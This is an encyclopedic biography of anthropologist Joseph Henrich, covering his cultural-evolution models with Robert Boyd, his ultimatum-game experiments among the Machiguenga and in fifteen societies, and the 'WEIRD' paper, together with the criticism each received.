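# Joseph Henrich: career, research, books and honors

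## From aerospace engineering to anthropology, 1991 to 1999

Joseph Henrich (born 1968) is an American anthropologist and a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard University. He studies how the skills, beliefs and norms that people learn from one another change over time, and how those changes have shaped human psychology and genes. Outside his field he is best known for a 2010 paper on "WEIRD" research subjects (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) and for two books for general readers. His first job was in the space industry, and he has since held professorships in anthropology, psychology, economics and human evolutionary biology.

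| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | General Electric Aerospace / Martin Marietta, Virginia | Test and evaluation systems engineer |
| 1993–99 | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Graduate student in anthropology (MA 1995, PhD 1999) |
| 1999–2002 | University of Michigan Business School | Visiting assistant professor and postdoctoral fellow |
| 2001–02 | Institute for Advanced Study, Berlin | Fellow |
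| 2002–07 | Emory University | Assistant, then associate professor of anthropology |
| 2006–16 | University of British Columbia | Associate, then full professor of psychology and economics |
| 2015– | Harvard University | Professor of human evolutionary biology |

Most of these dates come from Henrich's curriculum vitae (2019), and some of them overlap. The Berlin year was a fellowship he held during his Michigan appointment, in a research group on social norms convened by the economist Ernst Fehr. The other two overlaps are from when he changed universities, with Emory and British Columbia both listed for 2006–07, and British Columbia and Harvard both listed for 2015–16. He doesn't explain either one, but it may be because academics often formally keep an old post while starting a new one.

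### Two stacks of applications

Henrich studied aerospace engineering at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana. He told the Life Itself podcast in 2022 that he took an anthropology course in his first year and liked it, but not enough to give up engineering. Notre Dame had a program that let students combine an engineering degree with one in arts and letters. He graduated in 1991, after five years, with a BS in aerospace engineering and a BA in anthropology.

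Near the end of his time at Notre Dame, Henrich had two stacks of graduate school applications on his desk, one for space propulsion and one for anthropology. He had taken courses in orbital mechanics and thought about becoming an astronaut. Sending out both stacks made no sense to him, he told the podcast host David Perell in *Joe Henrich*, so he got a job.

Henrich's curriculum vitae places that job in Springfield, Virginia, at General Electric Aerospace, which Martin Marietta bought in 1993. On the Life Itself podcast he described the location as "an undisclosed location in Northern Virginia". He monitored and controlled equipment on the ground and in orbit in real time, ran large software systems on an IBM mainframe, and responded when something went wrong on the ground or aboard a vehicle. After two years he quit, moved to California and enrolled in the anthropology program at UCLA.

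Henrich wanted a science of culture there. His first adviser, Allen Johnson, had wanted the same thing, and in the 1970s wrote *Quantification in Cultural Anthropology*, a book about systematic data collection and how anthropologists could use computers. By 1993 this interest was unfashionable. Henrich told Life Itself that American anthropologists had always put long, close description of a community first, but had also counted things. He said a group at Yale under George Peter Murdock had coded whole societies so that researchers could compare their kinship systems or languages. From the 1970s, he said, postmodernism and French structuralism turned the discipline against numbers altogether. His advisers belonged to the generation before this change, and he had joined them without realizing how isolated they were.

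He tells the story more sharply in Vanderbilt University's *Joseph Henrich*, his 2026 report on the state of anthropology, where he describes a field "already sinking into a quagmire of epistemological conflict", or conflict over what counts as knowledge and how to get it. He cites two 1995 essays, by Roy D'Andrade and Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who disagreed about whether anthropologists should aim at objective description or at moral and political engagement. The dispute was real, but Henrich had taken a side in it and was judging it decades later. Anthropologists who stopped using quantitative methods would presumably not agree that their work had become less rigorous.

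### Robert Boyd and the models

UCLA required its anthropology graduate students to take courses across the field's branches, so Henrich, a cultural anthropologist, took a class in biological anthropology. There he learned of the idea that evolutionary biology could help explain culture, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had worked out in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Boyd, who was on the UCLA faculty, had an undergraduate degree in physics and a doctorate in ecology but no degree in anthropology. Henrich says that the university hired Boyd because it wanted to hire his wife, the primatologist Joan Silk, and that the anthropologists around him found his mathematical models odd. Henrich considers himself Boyd's first proper advisee.

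When the 1985 book came out, few scholars accepted cultural evolution as a legitimate scientific field, according to ASU News' *ASU expert in cultural evolution elected to National Academy of Sciences*, a notice of Boyd's 2025 election. Henrich says the field did not go by that name until about 2010.

Henrich defines culture as information that people acquire through learning, usually from other people. Cultural learning is acquiring that information by imitation, teaching or observation. Cultural evolution is change over time in the socially learned information that a population carries, and is also the name of the field that studies such change. Boyd uses the term broadly enough to include chimpanzees and many songbirds. He told the interviewer Walker, in *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, that humans differ from other animals because they copy accurately enough for improvements to accumulate.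 He gave the example of a macaque near Zurich that learned to drag crabapples into its cage with a stick. The other monkeys became very interested in sticks, but none of them learned the trick, so none could improve on it.

Boyd and Richerson start from individuals who have evolved to learn from others. In a model, they specify whom or what these learners copy, track the information in each mind from one generation to the next, and work out what happens to the population as a whole. Sociological facts, such as the existence of ethnic groups or marriage rules, are supposed to emerge as results. On this view, an institution is a set of learned social norms that governs some area of life.

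Conformist transmission shows how this works. It is a tendency to copy the most common behavior more often than its frequency alone would predict. Suppose a trait has two variants, A and B, and each learner looks at three people from the previous generation. If all three do A, the learner does A. If two of the three do A, an unbiased learner would adopt it two times out of three, but a conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of the bias. If only one of the three does A, the conformist's chance of adopting it falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − D/3. Now let p be the share of the population that does A. Averaging over every trio that a learner might happen to see gives the share in the next generation:

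p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Denton, Liberman and Feldman's *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission* (2021) gives this equation as the simplest model in chapter 7 of Boyd and Richerson's book. With p = 0.6 and D = 0.5, the added term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, so A rises from 60 to 62.4 percent. The term's sign depends on the last factor, 2p − 1, which is negative when A is in the minority, so with the same D, A would fall from 40 to 37.6 percent.

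This small effect compounds over generations. At the same strength, a trait that starts at 60 percent passes 90 percent in the eighth generation and keeps rising toward 100, while one that starts below half eventually disappears. Only a trait at exactly 50 percent stays where it is. If D is zero, the population doesn't change, because 60 percent of people do A and 60 percent of learners copy it. Social psychologists might well call that conformity too, since most people follow the majority. As *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024) explains, the technical term applies in this example only when learners adopt the common trait more than 60 percent of the time, and the population changes only because of that excess.

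### Why neighbors stay different

Henrich's first major contribution to this theory was a paper with Boyd, *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998). They wanted to know why neighboring groups keep different customs for generations even though people move, trade and marry between them. They give the example of two groups with different ideas about the proper bride price. In each group, 95 percent of people learn the local idea faithfully and 5 percent pick up the neighbors' idea. Henrich and Boyd say the gap then shrinks by 5 percent a generation. (If the borrowing goes both ways, as they describe it, the figure should be 10 percent.) At either rate, faithful copying is not enough to keep the groups different.

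Conformity can be enough to keep two groups different despite mixing. Suppose the equation above includes the same two-way mixing, with D again at 0.5, and the two groups start as mirror images, one mostly A and the other mostly B. A settles at about 91 percent in one group and 9 percent in the other, because conformist learning reverses the effect of mixing in each generation. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper, but the mechanism is the one Henrich and Boyd propose.

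Boyd and Richerson had already made this argument in 1985. They had also shown that natural selection could favor conformist learners where the environment differs from place to place, because the common local behavior is usually a good one for a newcomer to copy. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that environments also change over time, and that just after a change the common behavior is the wrong one. He argued that a bias strong enough to preserve group differences would also keep everyone stuck in the old ways.

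To find out, Henrich and Boyd built a simulation in which the environment varied across space and time. There were two environments and two behaviors, each suited to one of the environments. In every generation, individuals worked out for themselves which behavior was better if the evidence was clear enough, and otherwise copied others. Some then migrated, and those with the wrong behavior were less likely to survive. Genes set how much an individual relied on copying and how conformist that copying was. At the start, 99.99 percent of the population were pure individual learners with no conformist bias. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations, each for 300,000 generations, varying the stability of the environment, the amount of migration, the number of groups and the quality of the information available to individuals learning alone.

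Tooby's worry mostly did not hold up. When the environment stayed the same in 98 percent of generations, about two thirds of learning was social and conformity evolved to nearly its maximum strength. When the environment flipped in 30 percent of generations, social learning fell to about a fifth, yet conformity stayed above 80 percent of its maximum. Rapid change made copying less worthwhile, but those who copied still did best to copy the majority. Conformity collapsed only when the environment flipped in more than about 40 percent of generations. It also weakened when nobody migrated, because then almost everyone nearby was already doing the right thing and one person was as good to copy as another. With even a little migration, Henrich and Boyd found no case in which heavy social learning evolved without conformity. They concluded that humans are probably conformists, since humans plainly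 learn from each other.

Henrich and Boyd also considered other explanations of group differences. Some anthropologists attributed these differences to people's surroundings. Henrich and Boyd responded with the example of the Machiguenga and the Yora, two peoples of the Peruvian Amazon who use the same technology in overlapping stretches of forest. The Machiguenga live in single families or small clusters and have no tradition of raiding. The Yora live together in large houses, trace descent through the father and raid the Machiguenga. It is hard to see how the forest could explain these differences. A second explanation, that groups get locked into different but workable solutions, fits some cases better. European shipwrights, for example, did not adopt Chinese hulls, which would have required relearning the whole craft. But this does not explain why people in New Guinea never put feathers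 on their arrows, an easy improvement that coastal groups had probably seen for centuries. A third explanation was that groups punish people who break norms. Henrich and Boyd did not try to rule this out, and thought punishment might well work alongside conformity.

All this makes conformist transmission plausible, but later evidence on whether people really learn this way is mixed. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), participants in group experiments copy the majority disproportionately, but not all of them do, and they do it less than would benefit them most. They do it mainly when they join a new group whose members already know the local conditions, and much less when conditions have changed for everyone, roughly the situation in which Tooby expected conformity to be a mistake. There is less evidence from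 outside the laboratory. Researchers had often inferred conformity from an S-shaped relation between how common a behavior is and how often others adopt it. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (2016) casts doubt on that inference, since the same curve can appear when, for example, everyone copies a few elders or experts.

Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity*, went back to Boyd and Richerson's model and found that conformity does not always preserve differences between groups. Much depends on how many people a learner observes. With five or more, someone might follow a 60 percent majority but avoid a 95 percent one, as people do with fashions that have become too popular. A population can then settle into a stable mixture of both variants. The 1998 result is probably best read as showing that conformity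 could keep cultures different under fairly ordinary conditions, but not how often it does.

Henrich has said that at UCLA he wanted to move beyond simulations and build an empirical program around Boyd and Richerson's mathematics. Few anthropologists had the tools for that, so he took them from other disciplines. He worked with the psychologist Richard Nisbett on measuring psychological differences between populations and read Elinor Ostrom on cooperation well before her Nobel Prize. He also borrowed the ultimatum game from behavioral economics and used it among the Machiguenga while he was still a graduate student.

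He told Perell that without his engineering degree he could not have digested the models so easily, because he already knew how to think about processes and equilibria. He also believes the degree changed what he looks for. He told the New Statesman in 2020 that when he approaches a problem differently from his colleagues in the social sciences, it is because he is looking for "mechanical interconnections". He described models to Perell as a "mental prosthesis" for thinking clearly about a process, but said that a researcher who comes back from the field with a surprising result should be free to publish it without a model.

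## The ultimatum game in Peru and in fifteen societies

The ultimatum game, which Henrich took to the Machiguenga as a graduate student, has two players and a sum of money. The first player, the proposer, offers a share of the money to the second, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; if not, neither gets anything. They play only once, and neither learns who the other is.

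Suppose both players care only about money, and each knows this about the other. The responder will accept any offer above zero, because something is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible. With $20 to divide in whole dollars, the proposer keeps $19 and the responder takes $1.

Real players rarely do this. When economists ran the game in places like Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta, proposers offered 40 to 50 percent on average, and responders often refused offers below 20 percent. Many economists concluded that people have an innate sense of fairness, an innate desire to punish unfairness, or both. Henrich was the first to try the game outside industrialized societies, as he explains in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (2000).

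### Camisea

The Machiguenga of southeastern Peru traditionally moved around the forest in small family groups, hunting, fishing, gathering and growing manioc, a starchy root. In the thirty years before Henrich's study, missionaries, schools and markets had drawn most of them into villages of about 300 people. Many had begun to sell coffee and cocoa, and some worked for logging or oil companies. But each family still produced its own food and did not rely on other families for its welfare. Apart from recent river trips to the nearest towns, at least eight hours away, people almost never dealt with strangers.

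Henrich ran the experiment in Camisea, a village of 260 people, about 70 of them adults. The year is uncertain. Henrich did not give a date in the original paper. Some accounts give 1994 or 1995, while *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) dates the finding to 1996.

Henrich began by gathering 12 men and explaining the game in Spanish, their second language, from a fixed script. A bilingual schoolteacher explained it again in Machiguenga and showed them the money. Each man then came alone to Henrich's hut, heard the rules a third time and answered practice questions. Each man had to get at least two right before he learned his role and made his decision, with 20 soles in view, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging or oil companies. Henrich then recruited 30 more players at random from his survey of the village, usually visiting them at home. He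 turned away several people who still could not answer the questions after half an hour or more. He ended up with 21 pairs.

The average offer was 26 percent, and the most common was 15 percent. Only 10 of the 21 offers were below 20 percent, so some press accounts are wrong to say that a majority offered 15 percent. Responders refused one of those ten offers and accepted the other 20.

An offer of 15 percent gave the responder 3 soles, about a third of a day's pay. Hardly anyone thought it worth giving that up to deprive the proposer of the other 17. Several people told Henrich they would accept any amount, however much the proposer was getting. They seemed to feel they had just been unlucky to be responders.

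To check whether his procedure had caused the low offers, Henrich repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of anthropology graduate students at UCLA. Like the players in Peru, they belonged to a community of about 70 adults who knew him, and their average age was almost the same. He used the same script and practice questions, and set the stake at $160, about what a graduate student earned in 2.3 days as a reader. The average offer was 48 percent of the stake, and the most common was half, or $80.

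No one at UCLA refused an offer, but no one offered less than 20 percent either, so the control experiment shows a difference in what people offered but not in what they would accept. For evidence about what people would accept, Henrich relied on interviews and earlier experiments. In the interviews, students usually said they would refuse anything under about 25 percent. In the earlier experiments, responders refused two of four offers below 20 percent in Tokyo and five of seven in Jerusalem.

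The interviews also suggested different reasons for offering half. Some UCLA proposers thought most people would accept less, but wanted to be sure of their $80. The few Machiguenga who offered half said it was fair, and were certain their neighbors would have taken less. All of these Machiguenga proposers had had more contact than usual with Westerners, especially North American missionaries.

The Los Angeles control did not match the Peru experiment exactly. Henrich had an assistant in Peru but worked alone in Los Angeles, and he was a foreigner with useful things to give away to the Machiguenga but a fellow student to the Los Angeles participants. He argued that his position in Peru should, if anything, have made the Machiguenga more generous, since they had a reason to impress him. He concluded that if others could replicate the result, economists would have to stop assuming that everyone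 shares the same sense of fairness.

### From one village to fifteen societies

Henrich was at the University of Michigan Business School when the *American Economic Review* published the paper in September 2000. By then, efforts to replicate the study were well under way. In November 1997, a research network funded by the MacArthur Foundation had brought 12 experienced field researchers and several behavioral economists to UCLA for three days. Boyd and the economist Herbert Gintis directed the network and worked on the project with the economists Samuel Bowles, Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr. Together they adapted the games for remote places and for players who could not read. The field researchers then ran the games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, and the group met again two years later to compare results.

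Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), gave a first summary. Henrich joined Fehr's group in Berlin that year and moved to Emory in 2002. The team published its detailed accounts of each society in the book *Foundations of Human Sociality* (2004), followed by the long 2005 article. By then it had data from 564 pairs in the ultimatum game. These are some of the figures from the 2005 article:

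| Society | Livelihood | Average offer | Most common offer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting, trade | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening, foraging | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging, gardening | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging, gardening | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
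| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening, foraging | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening, foraging | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Gardening, foraging | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Both papers give the range of average offers as 26 to 58 percent, while the table gives 25 to 57 percent. Either range is much wider than the one economists had found among students. The Machiguenga were near one end, but their result was not an anomaly.

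The most surprising refusals came from the Au and the Gnau. Many of their proposers offered more than half, and responders turned down these offers about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues linked this to gift-giving in New Guinea, where accepting a large gift, even an unwanted one, puts a person in the giver's debt. The giver may later demand repayment at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as political support. People there often refuse such gifts, and may have refused large offers in the game for the same reason.

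The researchers also found parallels between offers and local customs in other societies. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share out, and Aché proposers mostly offered 40 percent or more. The Hadza also share meat, but grudgingly, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak it into their shelters. Hadza proposers made low offers, which responders often refused. In Lamalera, where whaling crews divide each catch by strict rules, nearly two thirds of proposers offered exactly half. These comparisons are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results and might have chosen other customs to explain different results.

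### Markets and cooperation

The team also ranked all the societies on two scales to look for a pattern. "Payoffs to cooperation" meant how far people's livelihood depended on working with others outside the immediate family, and market integration meant how much people relied on buying and selling in their daily lives. To produce the rankings, the field researchers stood in a line, compared the people they had studied with those their neighbors in the line had studied, and swapped places until no one needed to move.

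In 2001 Henrich and colleagues reported that the two rankings together explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. The figure in the 2005 article is 47 percent, or about 54 percent without the adjustment for the number of predictors. By then the team had also replaced the market ranking with a broader index, which averaged that ranking with rankings of settlement size and social complexity. Henrich knew the results of the games when he made the complexity ranking. His former adviser Allen Johnson made another without knowing them, and it closely matched Henrich's.

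The 2005 equation is simple enough to work through:

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 0.012 × (market index)

Lamalera scores 7 and 9, which gives a predicted offer of about 52 percent, compared with an actual offer of 57 percent. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, which gives about 34 percent, compared with an actual 26 percent. The equation ranks the two societies correctly but does not predict how low the Machiguenga offers were.

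Differences between groups accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers. Sex, age, schooling, relative wealth and working for wages did not consistently predict what people offered. The team also could not tell whether markets make people fairer or whether fairer societies adopt markets more readily.

A large offer does not prove that a proposer is generous either, since the proposer may fear refusal. Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most in each society, given how often responders there refused, and found that proposers typically offered more than that. Ordinary dislike of risk could not explain the gap. It would account for the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if they valued an even chance of $9 the same as four cents for certain. Pessimism could explain much of the gap, because proposers did not know how often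 people would refuse. In several societies, the average offer was just above what a very pessimistic and purely self-interested person would have offered.

Better evidence of generosity comes from the dictator game, in which the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. The researchers ran it in three of the societies, where the Orma gave 31 percent on average, the Tsimane 32 percent and the Hadza 20 percent. Giving nothing is the most common choice among students, but few or none of the players in these societies made that choice.

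### What the critics said

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed two dozen commentaries with the 2005 article. Most praised the project, and several also questioned what its numbers meant.

One problem was that procedures varied between societies. In 2001 the team had said that it used identical protocols everywhere, but the 2005 article lists eight differences. Some researchers paid people for turning up, for example, and some let players talk beforehand. In Lamalera the stake was cigarettes, because money would have looked like gambling, and responders there reacted to offers that the researcher had made up. The anthropologist Richard Sosis pointed out that group instructions and payments for turning up seemed to be more common where offers were high. Such details had affected one of his own pilot studies, in which members of Israeli kibbutzim, or collective communities, looked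 less cooperative than students because they had arranged their appointments a week ahead and did not want to leave with nothing. The difference disappeared once he treated both groups alike.

The team's best answer was that large differences remained even when the same researcher used the same procedure. Henrich had found average offers of 26 percent among the Machiguenga, 34 percent among the Mapuche of Chile and 48 percent at UCLA. In Ecuador, John Patton had found 25 percent among the Quichua and 43 percent among the Achuar, who live in the same community and often intermarry. The economist Vernon Smith accepted that the improvised changes had not materially affected the results, but added that he and his colleagues had lowered American undergraduates' average offer from 44 percent to 28 by changing how they presented the game and how players earned the role of proposer. The lower figure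 is close to the Machiguenga average. Producing it took deliberate effort, but it shows that a low average offer need not reflect a whole culture's idea of fairness.

The commentators worried less about small samples, perhaps because Henrich and colleagues had addressed them in a note. The average sample was 38 pairs, compared with 29 in a well-known study of students in four countries, and giving more weight to the larger samples barely changed the regression. This is a fair answer for most of the individual averages, although the figures for the Kazakhs and Torguuds of Mongolia rest on only ten pairs each. It does not address the comparison between societies, because the sample size for that comparison is the number of societies.

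The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith doubted that the games reflected daily life. Hadza households share more food in small camps than in large ones, yet offers were higher in the large camp. Among the Aché, people who shared more food did not make higher offers. The Quichua and Achuar had the same score for payoffs to cooperation and nearly the same score for markets, but played very differently. Among the Tsimane, people in villages nearer to town made lower offers, the opposite of what the market theory predicts. Smith concluded that markets and cooperation were "at best only part of the story".

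He also saw an inconsistency, because people who bring the habits of everyday life into the game should also bring their concern for reputation, even if the experimenter promises that no one will know what they did. Other critics doubted that anyone could keep such a promise in a small village. Roger Sullivan and Henry Lyle noted that refusals were most common among the Au, the Gnau and the Hadza, which the team had described as having almost no privacy. Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer added that the experimenter always knew what players had done, and might be the person they most wanted to impress.

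In their reply, Henrich and colleagues distinguished what people want from what they believe. They argued that growing up in a particular society shapes what people want, but that people can still see when a situation is anonymous, especially if they know and trust the researcher. They pointed out that players cooperate more when they expect to meet again, so players can evidently tell repeated encounters from one-time ones. But they conceded that their experiments could not show for certain whether the offers came from a taste for fairness or a mistaken belief about the game.

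Markets seemed to matter for whole societies but not for the individuals within them. The team explained this using the models Henrich had worked on with Boyd. If people copy successful neighbors, and those neighbors are often traders, the traders' attitudes can spread to people who never trade. Henrich set out the wider theory in *Why Humans Cooperate* (2007), written with Natalie Henrich, who had also worked on the Machiguenga experiments. The book combines an evolutionary account of cooperation with a study of the Chaldeans, a community of Iraqi Christians in metropolitan Detroit.

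### The second phase

By 2005 the team had begun a second round of experiments, designed to fix many of these problems. Henrich led it with Jean Ensminger, the anthropologist who had run the games among the Orma. The researchers followed shared protocols and deceived no one. They again worked with 15 populations, including some from the first round, and set the stake at a day's local wage.

The researchers all used the same three games, one of which was the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, responders now said in advance which of the possible offers they would refuse, so the researchers could learn whether people would refuse low offers even where nobody made any. The third game added an onlooker, who received half as much money as the first two players had to divide. If the onlooker disliked the first player's offer, he or she could give up a fifth of this money to fine the first player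 three times the amount given up.

The team also stopped lining up its anthropologists to rank societies by market integration, and instead measured the percentage of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. The results came out in *Science* in 2010, and Ensminger and Henrich gave a fuller account in *Experimenting with Social Norms* (2014), which they edited. People in populations that bought more of their food made more equal offers, and larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. Followers of a world religion, in practice Christianity or Islam, also made more equal offers, but not in every game.

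The link between markets and fairness therefore held with a better measure and more uniform procedures. It was still a correlation, and the new protocols could not rule out Smith's suspicion that people play with their reputation in mind even when no one is supposed to be watching.

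## British Columbia, the "WEIRD" paper and The Secret of Our Success

While the second round of experiments was starting, Henrich interviewed for a job in anthropology at the University of British Columbia, in Vancouver. By his account in Pacific Standard's *We Aren’t the World*, the department received his talk with hostility. He recalled that some professors suggested that what he was doing was bad, and that someone used the word "unethical". According to the magazine, some anthropologists found his use of games and statistics to compare other cultures with the West heavy-handed and invasive.

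Other people at the university liked his work and created a position for him, split between economics and psychology, though he had trained as an anthropologist. He moved there from Emory in 2006 and also held a Canada Research Chair, a research professorship that the Canadian government pays for.

In psychology he met Steven Heine, who studied how culture shapes people's ideas of themselves, and Ara Norenzayan, who studied religious belief. The three began collecting studies that, like Henrich's work with the Machiguenga, had found large differences where researchers expected none.

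### The WEIRD paper

In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan asked how far psychologists can generalize from the people they usually study. They started from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's analysis of studies published in leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. In those studies, 68 percent of the subjects came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialized countries, which had 12 percent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted only of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

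Henrich and colleagues argued that psychologists had rarely checked whether people everywhere respond alike, and that their usual subjects were often at one end of the range of human responses. If people do respond alike, any group will do as a sample. If they differ, a group near the middle of the range still gives a rough idea of the average, but a group at one end does not.

"The Weirdest People in the World?" compares industrialized societies with small-scale ones, then Western societies with non-Western ones, then Americans with other Westerners, and finally the Americans psychologists usually study with other Americans.

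The most striking example from small-scale societies in "The Weirdest People in the World?" is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Most Americans who see two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with fins that open outward, judge the finned line to be longer. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested children and adults in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale. They varied the lengths to find when people judged the lines equal. For American undergraduates, the line with arrowheads had to be about a fifth longer, the largest difference in any group. The researchers could not detect the illusion among the San, foragers of the Kalahari.

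Segall's team suggested that people who grow up in rooms with square corners learn to read converging lines as a sign of depth, so they take the finned line to be farther away and therefore longer. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the 16 societies differed in much more than their buildings. Henrich and his colleagues cared more about the differences between societies in how they saw the illusion than about the cause, since a psychologist who had tested only Americans could easily have taken the illusion for a fixed feature of human eyesight.

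To contrast Western with non-Western societies, Henrich and his coauthors cited experiments in which students put money into a common fund and could pay to fine one another. In the United States, Britain and Australia, students mostly fined people who gave too little. In about half of the places tested, many students also fined people who gave more than they themselves did, which canceled out the usual benefit of fines for cooperation. Within the West, a survey in six countries found that only Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavors to a choice of 10.

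The comparison among Americans is less clear-cut. In the dictator game, adults in Missouri gave away 47 percent on average and college freshmen 32 percent. Here the adults were the unusual ones, since the students gave about as much as the Orma and the Tsimane had in the first round of experiments.

Henrich and his two colleagues concluded that WEIRD people are "frequent outliers" and may be one of the worst groups from which to generalize about humanity. They also argued that nobody yet knew how to predict which findings would hold everywhere. But they did not deny that there is a human nature, and they listed findings that seemed to hold very widely. For example, people in many societies recognize the same basic facial expressions, and Amazonian peoples with few number words estimate quantities much as other people do. The researchers took no position on whether culture, surroundings or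 genes caused the differences they described, and they accepted that undergraduates are suitable subjects when the question is only whether humans can do something at all.

### What the commentators disputed

A well-known social psychologist had warned Henrich and his coauthors that colleagues would probably spit on them. By their own count, though, 23 of the 28 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with the "WEIRD" paper largely supported them, and only one firmly disagreed. They acknowledged that their strongest opponents might not have written in.

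Some supporters had serious reservations. Will Bennis and Douglas Medin, psychologists at Northwestern University, agreed completely that psychology relied too much on WEIRD subjects, but doubted that those subjects were especially unusual. They argued that researchers choose topics that interest people like themselves and refine their methods until they get strong results at home. They compared this to testing jokes on American students, keeping the ones that got laughs and then trying them abroad. The Americans would seem to have an extreme sense of humor. If Chinese rice farmers had founded psychology and begun by studying one another, they would now look like the outliers.

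Henrich and colleagues replied that a society needs wealth, a scientific tradition and an interest in individual minds before it can build up a large body of psychological research, so the first society to do so was likely to be unusual. This is plausible, but it does not answer the point about the jokes, which they largely conceded. They wrote that it was an open question whether WEIRD people would still stand out once researchers had studied everything that matters to people elsewhere. The case for broader samples still holds after this concession, but the claim that psychologists had picked one of the worst possible groups is much less certain.

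Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch, anthropologists at the London School of Economics, found it odd that an article against careless generalization grouped so many different peoples together as "small-scale societies", when the economic games had shown that these peoples can differ from one another as much as they differ from Westerners. They also defended anthropology's caution about experiments. They argued that a question that makes sense in one society can produce a misleading answer in another, so researchers should first do long fieldwork to learn how the people they study see things. Henrich and colleagues answered that the available data had determined the categories, and that their graphs showed each society separately. They agreed that experiments need fieldwork, but wanted the fieldwork to be systematic and quantitative.

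In *Beyond WEIRD*, Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich (2020) complained that researchers still treated WEIRD and non-WEIRD as two uniform kinds of society, when the term was meant only as a reminder to think about who takes part in a study. The misunderstanding is easy to explain, because counting the percentage of WEIRD participants, as the three do in the same article, requires classifying every sample as WEIRD or non-WEIRD.

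Another objection, from Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber, was that different results do not necessarily show that people think differently. In the ultimatum game, players have to decide for themselves whose money it is. The whalers of Lamalera, who hunt together, might see it as belonging to both players, while a Machiguenga farmer might see it as his own. Both could have the same sense of fairness and still make very different offers. Henrich and colleagues replied that the second round of experiments had used clearer instructions, tests of understanding and interviews, which had made little difference. On other topics, such as attention and reasoning, they noted that quite different methods supported the same conclusions, and that researchers using the same methods often found similarities between populations too.

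That is a good answer to the suggestion that the differences come only from the methods used. It is less convincing about the games, because the team itself had attributed the refusals in New Guinea to what accepting a large gift means there. The anthropologist Richard Shweder took this as evidence that the Au and the Gnau were not really playing the same game as American students.

Only one commentary, by Lowell Gaertner and three colleagues, firmly disagreed. It concerned people's wish to see themselves favorably. As Henrich and colleagues summarize it, Gaertner's group thought this wish was universal, with Westerners flattering themselves about their individual qualities and East Asians about qualities that matter to a group. Henrich and colleagues accepted that one common measure, which asks people whether they are better than average, supports this view. But they said that 11 other methods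 did not, and that Gaertner's group had left out most of the contrary studies. Heine had done much of the research on one side of this dispute, which Henrich and colleagues described as ongoing.

### Psychology's samples since 2010

The article became widely known, but it did not quickly change whom psychologists study. *Beyond WEIRD* reports that about 95 percent of participants in studies in *Psychological Science*, one of the field's leading journals, came from WEIRD populations in both 2014 and 2017. In developmental psychology, the share rose slightly, from 91.7 percent in 2008 to 92.4 percent in 2015. It was lower in two evolutionary psychology journals, at 81 percent in 2015 and 2016. The proportion of studies in *Psychological Science* that did not report where their participants came from rose from 11 percent in 2014 to about a quarter in 2017.

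These counts end only seven years after the article came out. By 2020, some editors had begun to ask for more varied samples, and the journal *Evolution and Human Behavior* required authors to describe their participants in the abstract. Large studies comparing many countries had also become more common. One measured patience, trust, generosity and attitudes to risk in 80,000 people in 76 countries.

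Some of the new work strengthened the original argument. In 2010 Henrich and colleagues had listed the "Big Five" model of personality, which sorts traits into five broad dimensions, among the findings that seemed to hold widely. Later research with the Tsimane of Bolivia found only two dimensions, and neither resembled any of the five. Coren Apicella and her colleagues studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. They found it among Hadza who lived near markets, but not among those who lived farther away. The researchers warn against treating the more remote Hadza as a picture of natural human behavior, since strong norms of sharing may weaken the effect.

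### Food taboos on Yasawa

Before he moved to Vancouver, Henrich had also begun fieldwork on Yasawa Island, in northwestern Fiji. He worked there most summers from 2003 to 2011, according to his Harvard University profile. The islanders grow yams and cassava and get most of their protein from reef fish. At the time, their villages had no markets, electricity or cars.

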